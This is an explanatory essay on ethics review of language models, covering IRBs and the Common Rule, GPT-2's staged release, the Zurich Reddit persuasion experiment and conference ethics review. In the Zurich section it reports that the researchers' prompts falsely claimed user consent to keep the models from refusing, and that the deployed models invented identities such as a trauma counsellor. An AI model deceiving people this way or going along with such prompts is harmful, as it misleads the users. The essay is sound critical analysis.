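# Ethical Review of Language Models as AI Capability Grows

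## What ethical review is and how language models came under it

In an ethics review, someone not involved in a piece of work makes a structured judgement about whether it is ethically acceptable and on what conditions. The best-known form comes from medicine. A research ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, reviews research on people before it starts. Since 2019, universities, conferences, companies and governments have introduced their own reviews for language models. A language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. This allows it to write, answer questions and, in recent versions, operate other software. Some of the new reviews closely resemble those of a research ethics committee, but others have little in common with them except the name.

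### Review and its neighbours

Ethics review is easy to confuse with other activities, including legal compliance and safety testing. Legal compliance means following binding rules. *The Only Way is Ethics* (Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024), a guide for researchers who work with language models, contrasts the European Union's AI Act, which is law, with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, which organisations follow voluntarily. Lawful work can still be unethical, and an ethics reviewer can reject it. Safety testing uses evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, but somebody must still decide whether the results are tolerable.

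An audit is an examination of a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard, made by someone outside the team responsible. Review boards do little auditing. According to *Institutional Review Boards Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not expect them to routinely observe consent interviews or inspect study records, although they may do so when they have concerns about a study. Writing principles also differs from ethical review, because someone must still apply a principle such as "do no harm" to decide a case. An impact assessment is a documented procedure for identifying whom a system may affect, how badly, and what its makers will do about it. It counts as ethical review only if someone outside the project has to accept its conclusions.

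### The four questions, and a drug trial

Forms of ethical review differ in what triggers them, what the reviewers examine, who decides, and what that decision can stop. In a hospital trial of a new drug, all four are clear.

A plan to do research on human subjects triggers ethical review. A human subject is a living person from whom a researcher gets data by interaction or intervention, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. A review board must approve the written plan, or protocol, before a trial begins. The company sponsoring the trial must also submit the protocol to the FDA. WCG's *Can a protocol get IRB approval during the 30-day IND waiting period*, a page from a trial services company, explains that the two steps can come in either order but the trial needs both.

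The federal rules, published online as eCFR's *IRB Functions and Operations*, require the board to find that the procedures minimise risk to the subjects, that the remaining risk is reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge, that the choice of subjects is equitable, and that the researchers will obtain informed consent and protect privacy. Under the same rules, the board should not consider possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy, and this exclusion matters a good deal for language models.

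An institutional review board has at least five members, including scientists, doctors and lay people, as the FDA's *What Patients Need to Know About Institutional Review Boards* explains. A member with a conflicting interest may supply information but takes no part in the review. The World Health Organization's *Standards and Operational Guidance for Ethics Review of Health-Related Research* (2011) is stricter about conflicts of interest. It says that an institution's senior decision-makers should not sit on its review committee and that the institution must protect members from retaliation.

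The board may approve the trial, require changes or reject it. Under the federal rules, hospital officials cannot approve a study that the board has not approved. After approval, the board reviews the study at least once a year and can suspend it after unexpected serious harm. Researchers may not change the study without new approval, except to remove an immediate hazard.

### Where committee review came from

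Committees acquired these powers after doctors had abused the people they studied. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 came out of the trials of physicians who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. In the United States, researchers in the Tuskegee syphilis study left disadvantaged rural Black men untreated long after an effective treatment became generally available, to avoid interrupting the project. The National Research Act of 1974 created a commission to identify the principles that should govern research on people, which it published in the *Belmont Report* (1979).

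The US rules on research with human subjects are still based on three principles, according to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who cannot, so researchers must obtain informed consent. Beneficence means avoiding harm, maximizing possible benefits and minimizing possible harms, which requires weighing risks against benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it, so it requires scrutiny of how researchers select their subjects. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, most subjects were poor ward patients, while private patients received the improved care.

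Requiring a committee's prior approval meant that researchers no longer judged for themselves whether their work followed ethical principles. The 2024 version of the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964) requires this approval before the research begins. The committee must be independent enough to resist the researcher and the sponsor, and must include at least one member of the general public.

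The commission also distinguished practice, which aims solely at the good of a particular patient, from research, which aims at generalisable knowledge, and concluded that an activity with any element of research should be reviewed. In a footnote to the Belmont Report, it declined to set policy on social experimentation because the problems might differ substantially from those of medicine, and it left the matter to a successor body. Forty years later, the public release of language models raised questions much closer to those of social experimentation than to those covered in the report's main text.

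### GPT-2 and the staged release

In February 2019, the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. GPT-2 could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent prose, though a good sample usually took a few tries and the model sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would withhold the trained model, the dataset and the training code, and release only a much smaller version and a technical paper. It cited fears that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

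Opinion on withholding GPT-2 was divided from the start. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought it was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative, with many seeing nothing special in the model and no good reason to withhold it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, left open whether withholding was correct but objected to hinting at danger without evidence. That objection had merit in February, when OpenAI had listed possible misuses but had measured very little about any of them.

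In May 2019 OpenAI replaced its refusal to release the full GPT-2 model with what it called a staged release, publishing progressively larger versions with time to study each. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) gives the schedule as 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Four outside institutions studied the models in the meantime, some under a negotiated legal agreement.

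One of these partners, Cornell University, asked people how credible they found the output. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports average scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. The inference is reasonable for a single step, but because each stage becomes the baseline for the next, a series of small increases can pass review when the same total increase, made all at once, might not have.

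OpenAI's classifier recognised text from the largest GPT-2 model about 95% of the time, but a detector with that accuracy can still produce mostly false flags when synthetic text is rare. If one text in a hundred is synthetic, a detector that errs on 5% of texts of either kind would, among 10,000 texts, catch 95 of the 100 synthetic ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 human ones. About five flags in six would be false. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* accordingly put the accuracy a working system would need at 99.9% or higher.

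The Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that GPT-2 could produce consistent propaganda for four extremist ideologies after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of texts. OpenAI monitored public forums and found discussion of misuse and a few explicit plans, but no clear cases of people sharing malicious code. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring detects amateurs far better than it detects state-sponsored groups, which had the most resources and motivation. The lack of strong evidence of misuse was therefore only mildly reassuring.

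Measured against the four questions, the process was about half an ethics review. OpenAI started it because of its own concerns. The examination was broad enough to cover effects on society that a trial board would have to ignore. But OpenAI judged its own work, since the outside partners contributed findings and had no vote. OpenAI could also hold back only its own copy of the model. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a model over five times as large. Staged release can also fail outright. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some experts still recommend the method, but it also describes the case of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose developer first offered the model only through a hosted service. The model's weights (its parameter values) leaked 12 days later.

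### From biased text to autonomous action

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, appeared in 2020 with 175 billion parameters. The company kept the weights private and offered access through an online interface, which let it cut off abusive customers but made the model harder for outsiders to examine. Bias was by then a leading concern. The GPT-2 team had found that its model associated the word "criminal" with men and "God" with Christianity, but found no statistically significant difference in gender, race or religious bias between the two largest versions. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that no standard methods existed for analysing such bias.

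Outside reviewers need access to a model, which its developer controls. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who should get a model early, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access after publishing unflattering results. Such a board would have provided some of the independence that the GPT-2 process lacked, but as described, it could decide only who got early access and could not forbid a release.

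Public chatbots brought back the question of human subjects. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and Pournaras (2023), in *Science in the Era of ChatGPT, Large Language Models and Generative AI*, examined what ethics committees should now ask. Study participants who talk to ChatGPT also pass information to OpenAI, and the researcher cannot fully control what the company collects. Participants therefore need to know the company's terms as well as the study's. Pournaras adds that the release of ChatGPT can itself be seen as research by OpenAI, with user feedback as the data. On that view, users had joined a very large study under terms of use instead of a consent form. Review boards were poorly placed to respond because, as Pournaras observes, they mainly address effects on participants before the research starts and do not explicitly address its wider effects on society.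 Academic studies could go wrong too, as when University of Zurich researchers posted model-written arguments to unsuspecting users of the forum site Reddit.

With the agents of 2025 and 2026, reviewers had to judge actions as well as text. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks. GPT-2's output could mislead people only after someone posted it, whereas an agent can send a message or run code itself. Reviewers now need to know what permissions the system has, who is monitoring it and who can stop it. Older forms of review can miss all of this. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on agents that plan experiments, answers a conference checklist's question about IRB approval by saying that two unpaid labmates assessed the outputs and that its authors considered formal review unnecessary. That may well be right about the labmates, but the question is not designed to cover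 the agents.

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, do much of the judging of agents. They typically publish a system card with each model, which reports its tests, risks and safeguards. Several also have a frontier safety framework, a published policy that sets out their tests, safeguards, decision-makers and capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers stated safeguards or a halt. Developers also use models inside the company, often before any public release. This is called internal deployment.

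As of December 2026, the strongest models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research there. They have also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. More than a billion people use AI. Methods for aligning these models with human intentions and monitoring them remain imperfect.

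### What older review takes for granted

The hospital committee can do its job because a drug trial is straightforward to judge. The drug stays the same throughout the trial, and its use is known, down to the dose. The committee decides before the first patient enrols, and its members are competent to judge the trial or can consult someone who is.

None of this can be assumed for a language model. Other people can change it after release, as the Middlebury fine-tuning experiments showed in 2019, and no protocol lists the uses of a general-purpose system. A model may already be deployed internally before anyone decides whether to release it. Human reviewers may be unable to check the work of a system that outperforms human experts. Technology also tends to change faster than the rules and institutions meant to govern it. This pacing problem makes each difficulty worse, particularly when benchmark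 scores climb within months. There is also some doubt about whom review should protect, since an AI system might itself be a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally for its own sake.

Medical boards, though, have always had to review research that changes. They handle amended protocols, unexpected harms and yearly re-examination, and some of those procedures may carry over to language models. We don't yet know which of the old assumptions (a fixed object, a known use, a clear moment of decision, a competent human judge) rising capability weakens, or whether any form of review can work without them.

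## Research on people: what ethics committees cover and miss

Studies of language models often involve people who talk to a chatbot, rate its answers or read its writing. Research ethics committees already have authority over many of these studies. In the United States, they apply the Common Rule, a federal regulation from 1991. Federal agencies revised the rule substantially in 2017, after health research had shifted from direct contact with patients towards the analysis of stored data and samples, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). Researchers have had to comply with the revised rule since January 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT appeared.

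### How a committee decides

A study can fall outside review under the Common Rule at several steps. The rule, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), covers only research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates.

The activity must also be research, meaning a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Whether an activity qualifies therefore depends on its purpose. A psychologist who shows two versions of a chatbot to different groups of people for a journal article is clearly doing research, but a company that does the same thing with its customers only to decide which version to sell can argue that it is not.

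The research must also involve a human subject, whom the investigator studies either "through intervention or interaction" or by handling identifiable private information. Intervention includes manipulating someone's surroundings for research, and interaction includes any communication between investigator and subject. Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was recording it or that it would not become public, as with a medical record. It is identifiable if the investigator can readily work out whose it is.

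Some research on human subjects is exempt, including many surveys and interviews, observation of public behaviour, and new uses of publicly available information. So are "benign behavioral interventions", brief and harmless procedures, such as an online game, that adults agree to in advance. A study that deceives its subjects does not qualify for this last exemption unless they agreed beforehand to be misled or kept unaware.

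If the study is not exempt, the committee assesses its risk. The risk is minimal if the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. For listed kinds of minimal-risk research, the chair or one experienced member can approve the study alone, and the committee normally does not have to review it again each year.

The committee must then weigh the study's risks against its benefits. Under section 46.111(a)(2) of the rule, it must consider the importance of the knowledge that the study may produce, but not the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". This makes the weighing lopsided, because the committee counts the value of new knowledge but not the harm that others might do with it.

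Subjects must normally give informed consent. A committee may waive this if it finds that the study meets five conditions:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk.
2. Researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
3. If they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably use it in a non-identifiable form.
4. The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
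5. Whenever appropriate, the subjects will receive further information afterwards.

### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers tested how well language models could change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. A member posts an opinion, other members argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to any comment that shifts their view. The researchers broke the forum's rules by running accounts that posted model-written comments without disclosing that a model wrote them.

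Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes three conditions, which they assigned to posts at random. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments. In the community-aligned condition, the researchers used a model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas. The system drafted 16 replies to each post, a model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes. A researcher reviewed every comment, with the stated aim of keeping out anything harmful or unethical.

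The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The researchers discarded posts that had since disappeared from the forum and analysed the remaining 478. Personalised comments earned a delta 18% of the time, generic comments 17% and community-aligned comments 9%, against roughly 3% for human comments. No forum user said they suspected that a machine had written the accounts' comments.

The reported rates may be too high. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about 8%. More than half the posts dropped out of the analysis, which would inflate the reported rates if people who had changed their minds were less likely to delete their posts. The personalised condition, which was the most intrusive, had no clear advantage over the generic one. The 95% confidence intervals were 13% to 25% for the personalised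 condition and 12% to 23% for the generic one.

Many of the comments included invented life stories. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The Decoder reports that accounts also posed as doctors, lawyers and veterans, and that one argued for killing people born with severe disabilities. The researcher who checked the comments let all of these through.

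The instructions to the models also described the forum's users as people who "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", and told the models not to worry about ethics or privacy. No user had consented. The most likely purpose of the false statement was to stop the models from refusing the task.

The researchers contacted the forum's moderators only after they had finished collecting data. In April 2025 the moderators told members about the study and said they had filed a complaint asking the university to block publication. The university's ethics commission investigated and gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It judged the risks minimal and recommended more thorough review and better coordination with online communities in future.

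The university replied that blocking publication was outside its purview and that suppressing the work would not be "proportionate to the importance of the insights". The committee's own sanction was a warning. After a public outcry, the researchers themselves decided not to publish, as the moderators had asked.

Under the Common Rule, a committee could have suspended the study only while it was running. But the subjects of a covert study don't know they are in one, so nobody complains until it is over.

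### Could the study have passed?

The Common Rule did not govern the Zurich experiment, but its tests help show where the disagreement lies. The experiment was plainly research, and the forum members were human subjects because the researchers communicated with them through the accounts and recorded the response. It would not have been exempt, because the researchers deceived people who had not agreed to be deceived. A committee could have approved it without consent only if it found that the experiment met all five conditions for a waiver.

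Opinion divides most sharply on the first of these, minimal risk. The definition refers to daily life, and strangers argue on Reddit every day and some of them lie, so the university's assessment has some support. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, rejected that assessment. She called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen and pointed to the forum's reaction as evidence of harm.

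The bioethicist Samia Hurst, a member of Switzerland's national advisory commission on biomedical ethics, gave a more specific reason in the Horizons interview *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*. She thought that having an AI pose as a trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, because people do not share traumatic events in everyday life. This argument is better because it would hold even if nobody had complained.

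Daily life is also an unstable standard of risk for this kind of research. If undisclosed machine-written arguments become normal online, an experiment that adds more of them will count as minimal risk, even if the people in it strongly object.

The researchers' main defence, which concerned the second condition, was that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. Most earlier experiments on persuasion by language models used paid participants who knew that researchers were watching, and who may not react as they would in ordinary life. The researchers also argued that forum members had invited counterarguments, and that society needed to know how persuasive the models were.

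These are good reasons for running a field experiment and for not labelling each comment. They are much weaker reasons for bypassing the moderators, who had helped with other studies and told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first. According to The Decoder, the researchers apparently knew that the moderators would have refused. A likely refusal shows that the community objects, but it doesn't make asking impracticable.

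Hurst would have required the moderators' permission. Researchers who work in a village or a school already need the consent of whoever is responsible for it, and she sees an online forum in the same way. She would also have required a debriefing, in which the researchers explain the study to everyone involved and let them withdraw their data. The researchers did promise in their abstract to disclose the experiment to the community once it had ended.

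Permission from moderators would also have addressed a harm that the Common Rule handles badly. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, argued that the experiment had damaged the forum itself, because members may no longer trust that they are debating with people. The approval criteria concern risks to subjects, and most of the forum's members were not subjects because they never received a comment from the accounts. The damage to the forum still affected them.

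The moderators also disputed what the committee had approved, alleging that the researchers moved towards personalised arguments without a further ethics review. If the allegation is right, part of the failure had nothing to do with AI, and the Common Rule's ban on unapproved changes would have covered it.

The invented identities are harder to blame on a failure to follow procedure. Hurst admitted that she might not have foreseen them had she been on the committee. A committee can read every question in a survey before anyone answers it, but with a language model it can read only the instructions. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) examines an earlier study in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. One paragraph of instructions led to about 1.4 million words of conversation,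 and the chatbot often used counselling techniques that the instructions never mentioned. Wardle and colleagues ask whether the intervention in such a study is the prompt, the model, or the conversation that the chatbot and participant produce together.

### Who counts as a subject

OpenAI had used the same forum for a different test of persuasion, working from a downloaded copy of the discussions. The moderators compared this favourably with the Zurich experiment because OpenAI did not experiment on people without their consent. Under the Common Rule, OpenAI's test probably had no human subjects, because the company did not interact with the posters and what people write on a public forum is not private information. Even if some of it were, the exemption for publicly available material would apply.

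That answer becomes harder to defend as models get better at inference. The Zurich researchers used a model to estimate people's age, ethnicity and politics from their public posts. The definition of a human subject includes a person about whom an investigator "generates" identifiable private information, so a profile inferred from public posts might qualify as such information even though the posts do not. That would depend largely on whether the researcher could readily identify the person behind a pseudonym.

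The same problem affects medical data. The Common Rule does not cover research on data that does not identify anyone, or secondary research on identifiable health records that federal privacy law already covers. A team could therefore train a medical model on a large number of patient records without full committee review. The Congressional Research Service notes concerns that AI is making it easier to re-identify people in supposedly anonymous data. The rule partly addresses this by requiring agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years and to list technologies that can produce identifiable information, but language models can change a great deal in four years.

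Companies' research on their own users is a larger gap. Suppose a company gives half of its chatbot's users a warmer, more flattering version and measures whether they become more attached to it. The company is manipulating people's surroundings to see how they respond. If it intends to learn something general about attachment to chatbots, the study meets the Common Rule's definition of research on human subjects. But the rule applies only if a federal agency funds or regulates the work, as the FDA does with studies of medical products.

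The rule excludes company research only when the federal government is not involved. Its definition of an institution includes "any public or private entity". A company may still set up a committee voluntarily, or work with a university that requires one.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, researchers must tell a subject that the study is research, what it is for, how long it will last and what risks it carries. The subject must also be free to leave without penalty, and the consent form may not waive the subject's legal rights. Users who only accept a company's terms of use may get none of these protections, and may never find out that there was an experiment.

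A university team with a federal grant might test whether an AI agent can organise an event by having it email caterers, negotiate with a venue and perhaps mislead someone about the budget. Under the federal rules, interaction means communication between "investigator and subject", and the agent is most naturally read as the investigator's instrument, much like a posted questionnaire. But a human subject is a person about whom the investigator obtains information. If the team records only whether the agent completed its task, it can argue that the study is about the agent and that the caterers are not subjects, even though they have spent time on a false enquiry and perhaps lost money.

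Review can also come too late. If researchers propose involving people in a study that was not planned to include them, the Common Rule requires a committee to approve the change first. This depends on a person proposing the change, but an AI agent with an email account can contact someone mid-run, before anyone on the team has thought of the study as involving people.

Researchers can sometimes satisfy an ethics committee without spoiling the experiment, as a study of automated science showed. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents the AI Scientist, an agent system that devises ideas in machine learning, runs the experiments and writes the paper. To test it, the researchers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, so the workshop's peer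 reviewers were the human subjects.

The University of British Columbia's ethics board approved the study, and the researchers got permission from the conference leadership and the workshop's organisers. Reviewers knew that a few of the submissions were AI-generated but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing any that might be AI-generated. One of the three AI-generated papers scored 6.33 on average, above the workshop's usual threshold for acceptance. The researchers withdrew all three, as they had decided in advance, to avoid setting a precedent before the field had agreed on standards.

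Like the Zurich study, this one deceived people by not telling them that the text they were judging was machine-written, but Lu and colleagues had warned them beforehand that this might happen. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the Zurich team. The workshop had 43 papers and a known list of reviewers, while r/ChangeMyView has millions of members who come and go, and a general warning might have made them suspicious of every comment. Still, the Zurich researchers could have tried a notice agreed with the moderators, and some loss of realism would have been acceptable.

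### Guidance and expertise

Committees are beginning to get guidance on such cases, mostly in medicine. In September 2026, WHO published recommendations for ethics committees, researchers, regulators, funders and policy-makers in *Artificial Intelligence-related health research: ethics review and oversight* (WHO, 2026). They cover health research, so a political persuasion experiment on a public forum would be outside their scope. For the United States, the Congressional Research Service asks whether the Common Rule gives people enough protection when researchers use their identifiable information to develop AI. It does not answer the question or address live experiments on a product's users.

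Wardle and colleagues find that current norms suit persuasion studies poorly. Advice on debriefing mostly assumes that a participant has seen one fixed item, such as a misleading article, which a researcher can correct afterwards. A chatbot adapts over many turns and may strengthen the belief it was meant to weaken. Some participants in the conspiracy study came away angry, and one told the chatbot that it was no use arguing with a computer. The transcripts are also a risk, because a long conversation about someone's health or politics can identify them even without a name.

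Wardle and colleagues want researchers to disclose their full prompts and model versions. They also propose an independent advisory board to consider whether it is right to try to persuade people on a given topic at all. Their reading of the Zurich case is less convincing. The university defended the value of the findings and declined to suppress them, but Wardle and colleagues take its quick response as a signal that such research "cannot be tolerated".

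Some researchers doubt that the committee members who review their work understand the technology. For *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers*, Fantus, Li and colleagues (2026) held two focus groups in 2024 with 13 people at five American academic institutions. One participant said it would help if review boards had "someone who actually understands AI". The participants had themselves learned ethics informally. One of them, who had studied the subject at medical school, began to take it seriously in machine learning only when journal reviewers raised it.

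We cannot judge how ready committees are from thirteen volunteers, more than half of them graduate students or research assistants. The complaint is still plausible, and it is easy to act on because the Common Rule already requires a board to have enough expertise for the research it commonly reviews and lets it invite outside specialists, who may advise but not vote.

### What new rules could change

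Fairly modest changes would close several of these gaps. A committee could ask to see the prompts and a sample of the output before it approves a study, and treat a new prompt or model as an amendment that needs approval. It could forbid models from claiming a personal history. This would have been simple to enforce in Zurich, where a researcher was already reading every comment before it went out. Committees could also require permission from an online community's moderators, as Hurst suggests, and review any research agent that can contact outsiders, whether or not the team expects it to.

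Bringing company research under ethics review would probably take legislation. The simplest change would be to apply the Common Rule's definitions regardless of who funds the research. Companies would object that they run too many product tests for a committee to review. The existing exemptions would not help much, because the one for benign interventions requires people to agree in advance. Lawmakers would have to separate trivial tests, such as changing the colour of a button, from attempts to change what users believe or how attached they become.

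Requiring review only for work meant to produce "generalizable knowledge" also gives companies an incentive to keep their results private, because doing so strengthens their case for avoiding review. It would be better to base the requirement on what a company does to its users than on what it plans to do with the findings.

Other gaps are deliberate. A committee reviews research, so it does not review a company's release of a persuasive model as a product. It protects living human subjects, so it does not consider any interests a model might have. It also may not weigh what other people will do with the results. The Zurich researchers warned that malicious actors could use the technique to sway public opinion or interfere in elections. Under section 46.111(a)(2), a committee could count revealing that danger as a benefit of the study, but could not count as a risk the possibility that publishing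 the method would add to it.

There is a reasonable case for keeping that exclusion. A board set up to protect a study's subjects has no particular skill in predicting effects on elections. If the board could reject research over its possible influence on policy, it could also block findings that its members or their institution disliked. This argument is strongest when the effects of research depend on many later decisions by other people, and weaker when the research produces a working system that anyone can copy and run, as language model research often does. Since 2020, some AI conferences have therefore asked authors and reviewers to consider effects on society.

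## Effects on society: impact statements and conference ethics review

Research on language models can affect people who took no part in it, such as a translator who loses work or a voter who reads machine-written propaganda. Research ethics committees do not weigh these effects under the Common Rule. In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in AI, began asking its authors and reviewers to consider them.

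### How NeurIPS reviews a paper

The procedure begins with authors, who in 2020 had to include a section in their NeurIPS papers on the good and bad consequences of their work for society. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) compared this requirement with committee review in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*. The NeurIPS requirement covered nearly every paper and a much wider range of effects, but it came later, when authors had already finished the research.

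A year later the organisers replaced the compulsory section with a checklist. One of its questions is whether the authors have discussed potential negative effects on society, which they may do anywhere in the paper.

Any of the technical reviewers, who judge the science, can then flag the paper for ethics review and name an area of concern, such as privacy or discrimination. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) explains that in 2021 the organisers assigned each flagged paper two ethics reviewers from a pool of 105, many of them from outside machine learning. The ethics reviewers mostly recommended that authors discuss a problem in the paper. Less often, they asked for further experiments, a different dataset or limits on the release of code.

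NeurIPS (2024) limited ethics reviewers to assessing ethical risks, "specifically those flagged by the primary reviewers". They also have no vote. In its latest call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) says that only the programme committee accepts or rejects papers, and that it rejects them on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation. Authors can still submit a rejected paper elsewhere or post it online.

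### The record since 2020

In 2020 the NeurIPS organisers sent a flagged paper to ethics review only if it also had strong technical reviews. According to Prunkl and colleagues, this left 13 papers. NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic datasets. The other two presumably passed unchanged.

In 2021 NeurIPS sent every flagged paper to ethics review, whatever its technical merit, because the organisers wanted to educate authors rather than police them. Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%. The conference accepted eight of these conditionally and rejected one, whose authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes in time. Ethics review led to about five rejections among more than 18,000 main-track submissions over two years.

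The NeurIPS organisers published two different counts of the papers flagged for ethics review in 2022. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, counted 500, with 419 in the main track and 81 in the datasets and benchmarks track. NeurIPS (2023) put the total at 474, or 4.37% of submissions, with 362 in the main track and 112 in the datasets and benchmarks track. For 2023, it reported 502 flagged papers, or 3.77% of 13,321 submissions.

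*Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports that the conference's main track had 21,575 submissions in 2025, up from 9,467 in 2020. It does not give the number of ethics flags, but the conference's fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2025) lists 641 ethics reviewers. If technical reviewers had flagged papers at the 2023 main-track rate of 3.2%, they would have flagged about 690. At two reports per flagged paper, each ethics reviewer would have had roughly two to write, which is a manageable load. The flagging is more likely to be the weak point, because it depends on technical reviewers, and the programme chairs acknowledge that growth makes it more likely that inexperienced people will handle a paper.

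Ethics flags have become more common at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes its reviews. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) reports 107 flagged submissions in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. The 2026 figure is about 5.6% of the 19,525 valid submissions that ICLR (2026) reported.

### What a falling flag rate can show

The NeurIPS ethics chairs took the lower rate of flagged papers in 2023 as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. They may be right, but the review form had also changed. From 2023, main-track reviewers had to name at least one area of concern when they flagged a paper. In 2022, they had named none for 80 of the 362 flagged papers. Without those 80, the 2022 main-track rate is 2.7% instead of 3.5%, which makes the 2023 rate of 3.2% an increase. Evidence from Luccioni and colleagues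 also supports this conclusion. They checked 115 flagged papers with no stated area and found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of them.

The new form makes the breakdown by topic hard to interpret too. The number of main-track papers flagged for discrimination, bias and fairness rose from 47 to 122, or from 13% of flagged papers to 31%. (The 2023 post gives 34%, apparently because it divides by the previous year's total.) Some of that increase may come from reviewers who would previously have left the area blank.

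Reviewers also disagree about what to flag. In a 2021 experiment, NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 of them and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The ethics reviewers did not agree much better. Among flagged papers read by two ethics reviewers, both found no ethical issue in about 35%, and they disagreed on another 26%. The organisers also searched for keywords, such as the names of datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons, and found papers that everyone had missed.

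Guidance to reviewers also affects how many papers are flagged. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, written for reviewers of language technology research, warn against flagging too many papers and describe common mistakes. If reviewers follow that advice, they will flag fewer papers even if the papers are no better.

A flag rate helps a conference plan how many ethics reviewers to recruit. To find out whether papers are improving, the conference would have to give ethics reviewers a random sample of submissions each year, including unflagged ones, and keep the criteria the same.

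### What authors wrote

The 2020 statements show what researchers write about harm when a statement is required. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They counted words automatically and read every statement of 60 words or fewer to see whether the researchers had in effect opted out. The average statement had 169 words. Researchers opted out in about 10% of papers overall, 25% of theory papers and 2% of applications papers. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. These measures are crude because they don't show whether a statement contains careful thought or padding.

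Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a random sample of 300 statements and sorted their contents into themes. Efficiency came up in 30%, bias or fairness in 24%, privacy in 19%, and work and employment in 6%. Another 6% discussed effects on the media, such as misinformation. Some authors listed only benefits. Efficiency was the most common of these themes, but it is mainly a technical merit, and authors often did not explain who outside the field would gain from it.

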